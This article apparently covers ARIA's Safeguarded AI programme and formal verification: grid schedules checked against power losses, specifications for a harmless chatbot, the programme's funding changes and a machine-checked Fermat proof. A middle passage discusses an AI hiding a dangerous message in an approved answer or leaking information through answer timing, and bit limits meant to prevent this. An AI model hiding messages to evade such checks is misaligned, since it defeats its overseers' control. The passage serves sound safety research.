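| Power lost at once | First schedule (150 gigawatt-seconds stored) | Second schedule (90 gigawatt-seconds stored) |
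|---|---|---|
| 1.5 gigawatts | 49.5 Hz | 49.2 Hz |
| 3 gigawatts | 49.0 Hz | 48.3 Hz |
| 4.5 gigawatts | 48.5 Hz | 47.5 Hz |

If the set of disturbances includes any loss of up to 3 gigawatts, the first schedule passes and the second fails. The checker doesn't have to predict which power station will fail, or when. In this case, a set-valued model rules out a dangerous schedule and allows a useful one, which Hatfield-Dodds doubts such models can do.

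Planning for every plausible trajectory stops being useful if the set of trajectories grows too large. If the set includes losses of up to 4.5 gigawatts, neither schedule passes, and the operator has to keep more generators running or buy faster batteries. If it includes an attacker who can disconnect every power station at once, no schedule passes. The formula doesn't specify which combinations of failures to leave out, so somebody has to decide.

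Customers cause a similar problem. A million kettles of 3 kilowatts each could draw 3 gigawatts if everybody switched them on together. If each is independently on for 2 per cent of the time, they draw an average of 60 megawatts, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 megawatts. Ammann says the approach can handle people when the law of large numbers applies to them, as it does here. But if a million households put the kettle on at half-time in the same football match, the kettles are no longer independent, and the operator needs a much wider bound for that evening.

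Proving that a neural network can run the grid is harder than checking one schedule. In her May 2026 revision of the *Safeguarded AI* plan, Ammann concedes that proving stability directly may be intractable. She suggests training a second network to produce a certificate, a mathematical function whose existence implies stability. A small program can then check the certificate. Another option is a fixed checker with a backup controller, which requires no proof about the network.

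### An AI that talks to people

Suppose an AI answers questions from the public, and its specification forbids any reply that leads to someone getting hurt. A user asks when the last bus leaves. If the world model allows everything a person is physically able to do after reading the answer, the user might catch the bus or might attack the driver. Every possible answer therefore fails the check, and so does saying nothing, since the user could attack somebody after that too.

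One example specification in Dalrymple's plan counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. Under this rule, not answering passes, but giving the bus time still fails because the set includes a user who finds the driver only with the help of the answer.

To let anything else through, the designers have to exclude some reactions.

| Reactions the model allows | What passes | Who the guarantee leaves out |
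|---|---|---|
| Anything physically possible | Only silence | Nobody |
| What a sensible, well-meaning adult would do | Nearly everything, including a recipe for poison | Criminals, children and people in crisis |
| What users did in past conversations | Replies like those that caused no recorded harm | Anyone who reacts in a new way |

An AI that is more persuasive than earlier ones could cause reactions that no recording contains. The compromise in the last row, which relies on a set of past reactions, would then be misleading.

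Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world and that people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could instead forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but that needs a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

Ammann suggests limiting how much an AI can communicate, in case it hides a dangerous message in an approved answer. If a proof shows that only one answer is correct, the AI can only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. One commenter turns this into a set-valued model of human psychology by assuming that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate a person.

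Nobody knows a safe value for N, and the commenter points out that an AI could also send information through the time it takes to answer. Ordinary conversation would exceed any low limit almost immediately, because thirty words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 can carry about 300 bits. The idea might work for questions with a single, formally defined answer, such as the cheapest schedule that meets a list of constraints.

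Some claims about a chatbot can still be proved. For example, software around it could block any message that contains a customer's account number, and a proof could show that the block always works. The proof doesn't need a model of the reader because it is only about the text the chatbot sends.

### What ARIA planned and what it funds

Dalrymple planned the programme for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research. The 2024 plan had three parts. Researchers would create a language for world models, specifications and proofs. A single organisation would adapt frontier AI to build world models with human experts and train controllers that a verifier could check. Other teams would then apply the results to physical systems such as power grids.

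The modelling language was to represent both probabilities and sets. Human teams would audit each model, because the verifier would treat the model as the truth about what could happen. Dalrymple hoped for a successful demonstration in at least one narrow domain, and a scientific consensus that people could use advanced AI through such gatekeepers. If this route was feasible and profitable, countries and companies might agree not to deploy advanced AI any other way.

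ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that the £18 million for that part went to the modelling and proof tools instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned call for applications to physical systems, though it will let the first round of those projects finish. The team on one of them has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

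ARIA is now spending £22 million of the programme's £59 million on eight cybersecurity projects. They will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, including systems that contain AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. ARIA asks for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. It had hoped that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but says this hope has proved wrong. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

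The change means the programme hasn't yet produced the kind of demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for. It doesn't show that conservative models of physical systems fail, because ARIA stopped before running the main test. The new projects also need much smaller world models. For a proof about software, the model has to describe the processor and what an attacker can do, rather than the weather, equipment and customers that a proof about a grid has to cover.

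Ammann still wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The theory projects also continue, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes their ultimate goal as a language that can "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains". The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### When proofs become cheap

In August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The work took about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. DAPLab (2026), which helped build the project's platform, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. The code is more than five times the size of the main library for Lean, the program that checked the proof. Anthropic reports that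 the agents ran on a general-purpose model and produced about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models write.

Machine proofs on this scale change what is practical for software. Programmers had already proved some important components correct, such as seL4, the small core of an operating system. Ammann notes that seL4 held up when security experts attacked it in real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, but that the effort of writing such proofs has scaled poorly with system size. If agents can do most of that work, requiring a proof with every program becomes much more realistic, and fewer safe programs would be rejected only because nobody had time to prove them safe.

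Making proofs easier to produce should help with physical systems too. Engineers could repeat a safety proof whenever they change a design, or try many disturbance sets to find which assumption affects the margin most. Checking the theory behind the tools could also catch mistakes like the ones Hirsch and colleagues found in standard theorems about reachable sets.

However, Lean only checks that a conclusion follows from its premises. Even in pure mathematics, somebody has to confirm that the agents proved the right statement. Anthropic used a program to compare its statement of Fermat's theorem with the one in Lean's library, and the two matched. A power grid has no such reference text, so engineers have to compare their model with measurements of the grid, which cover only the conditions under which they were taken.

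Dickson expected this. In a passage that Ammann's post quotes, he agrees that AI will help prove theorems, but says that many of the hardest problems come earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann replies that AI can help there too, by drafting models and looking for counterexamples, though she wants humans to audit the result. In her revised plan, she writes that as proofs get easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her reply to Dickson is reasonable, but the Fermat proof is weak evidence for it because the agents started from a precise statement and an existing human proof.

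In the grid example, agents could quickly prove that the first schedule keeps the frequency above 48.8 hertz after a loss of 3 gigawatts, provided the batteries respond within two seconds. If a faulty connection delays their response to three seconds, the frequency falls to 48.5 hertz. Lean would still accept the proof, and the engineers would find the fault only by testing the batteries.
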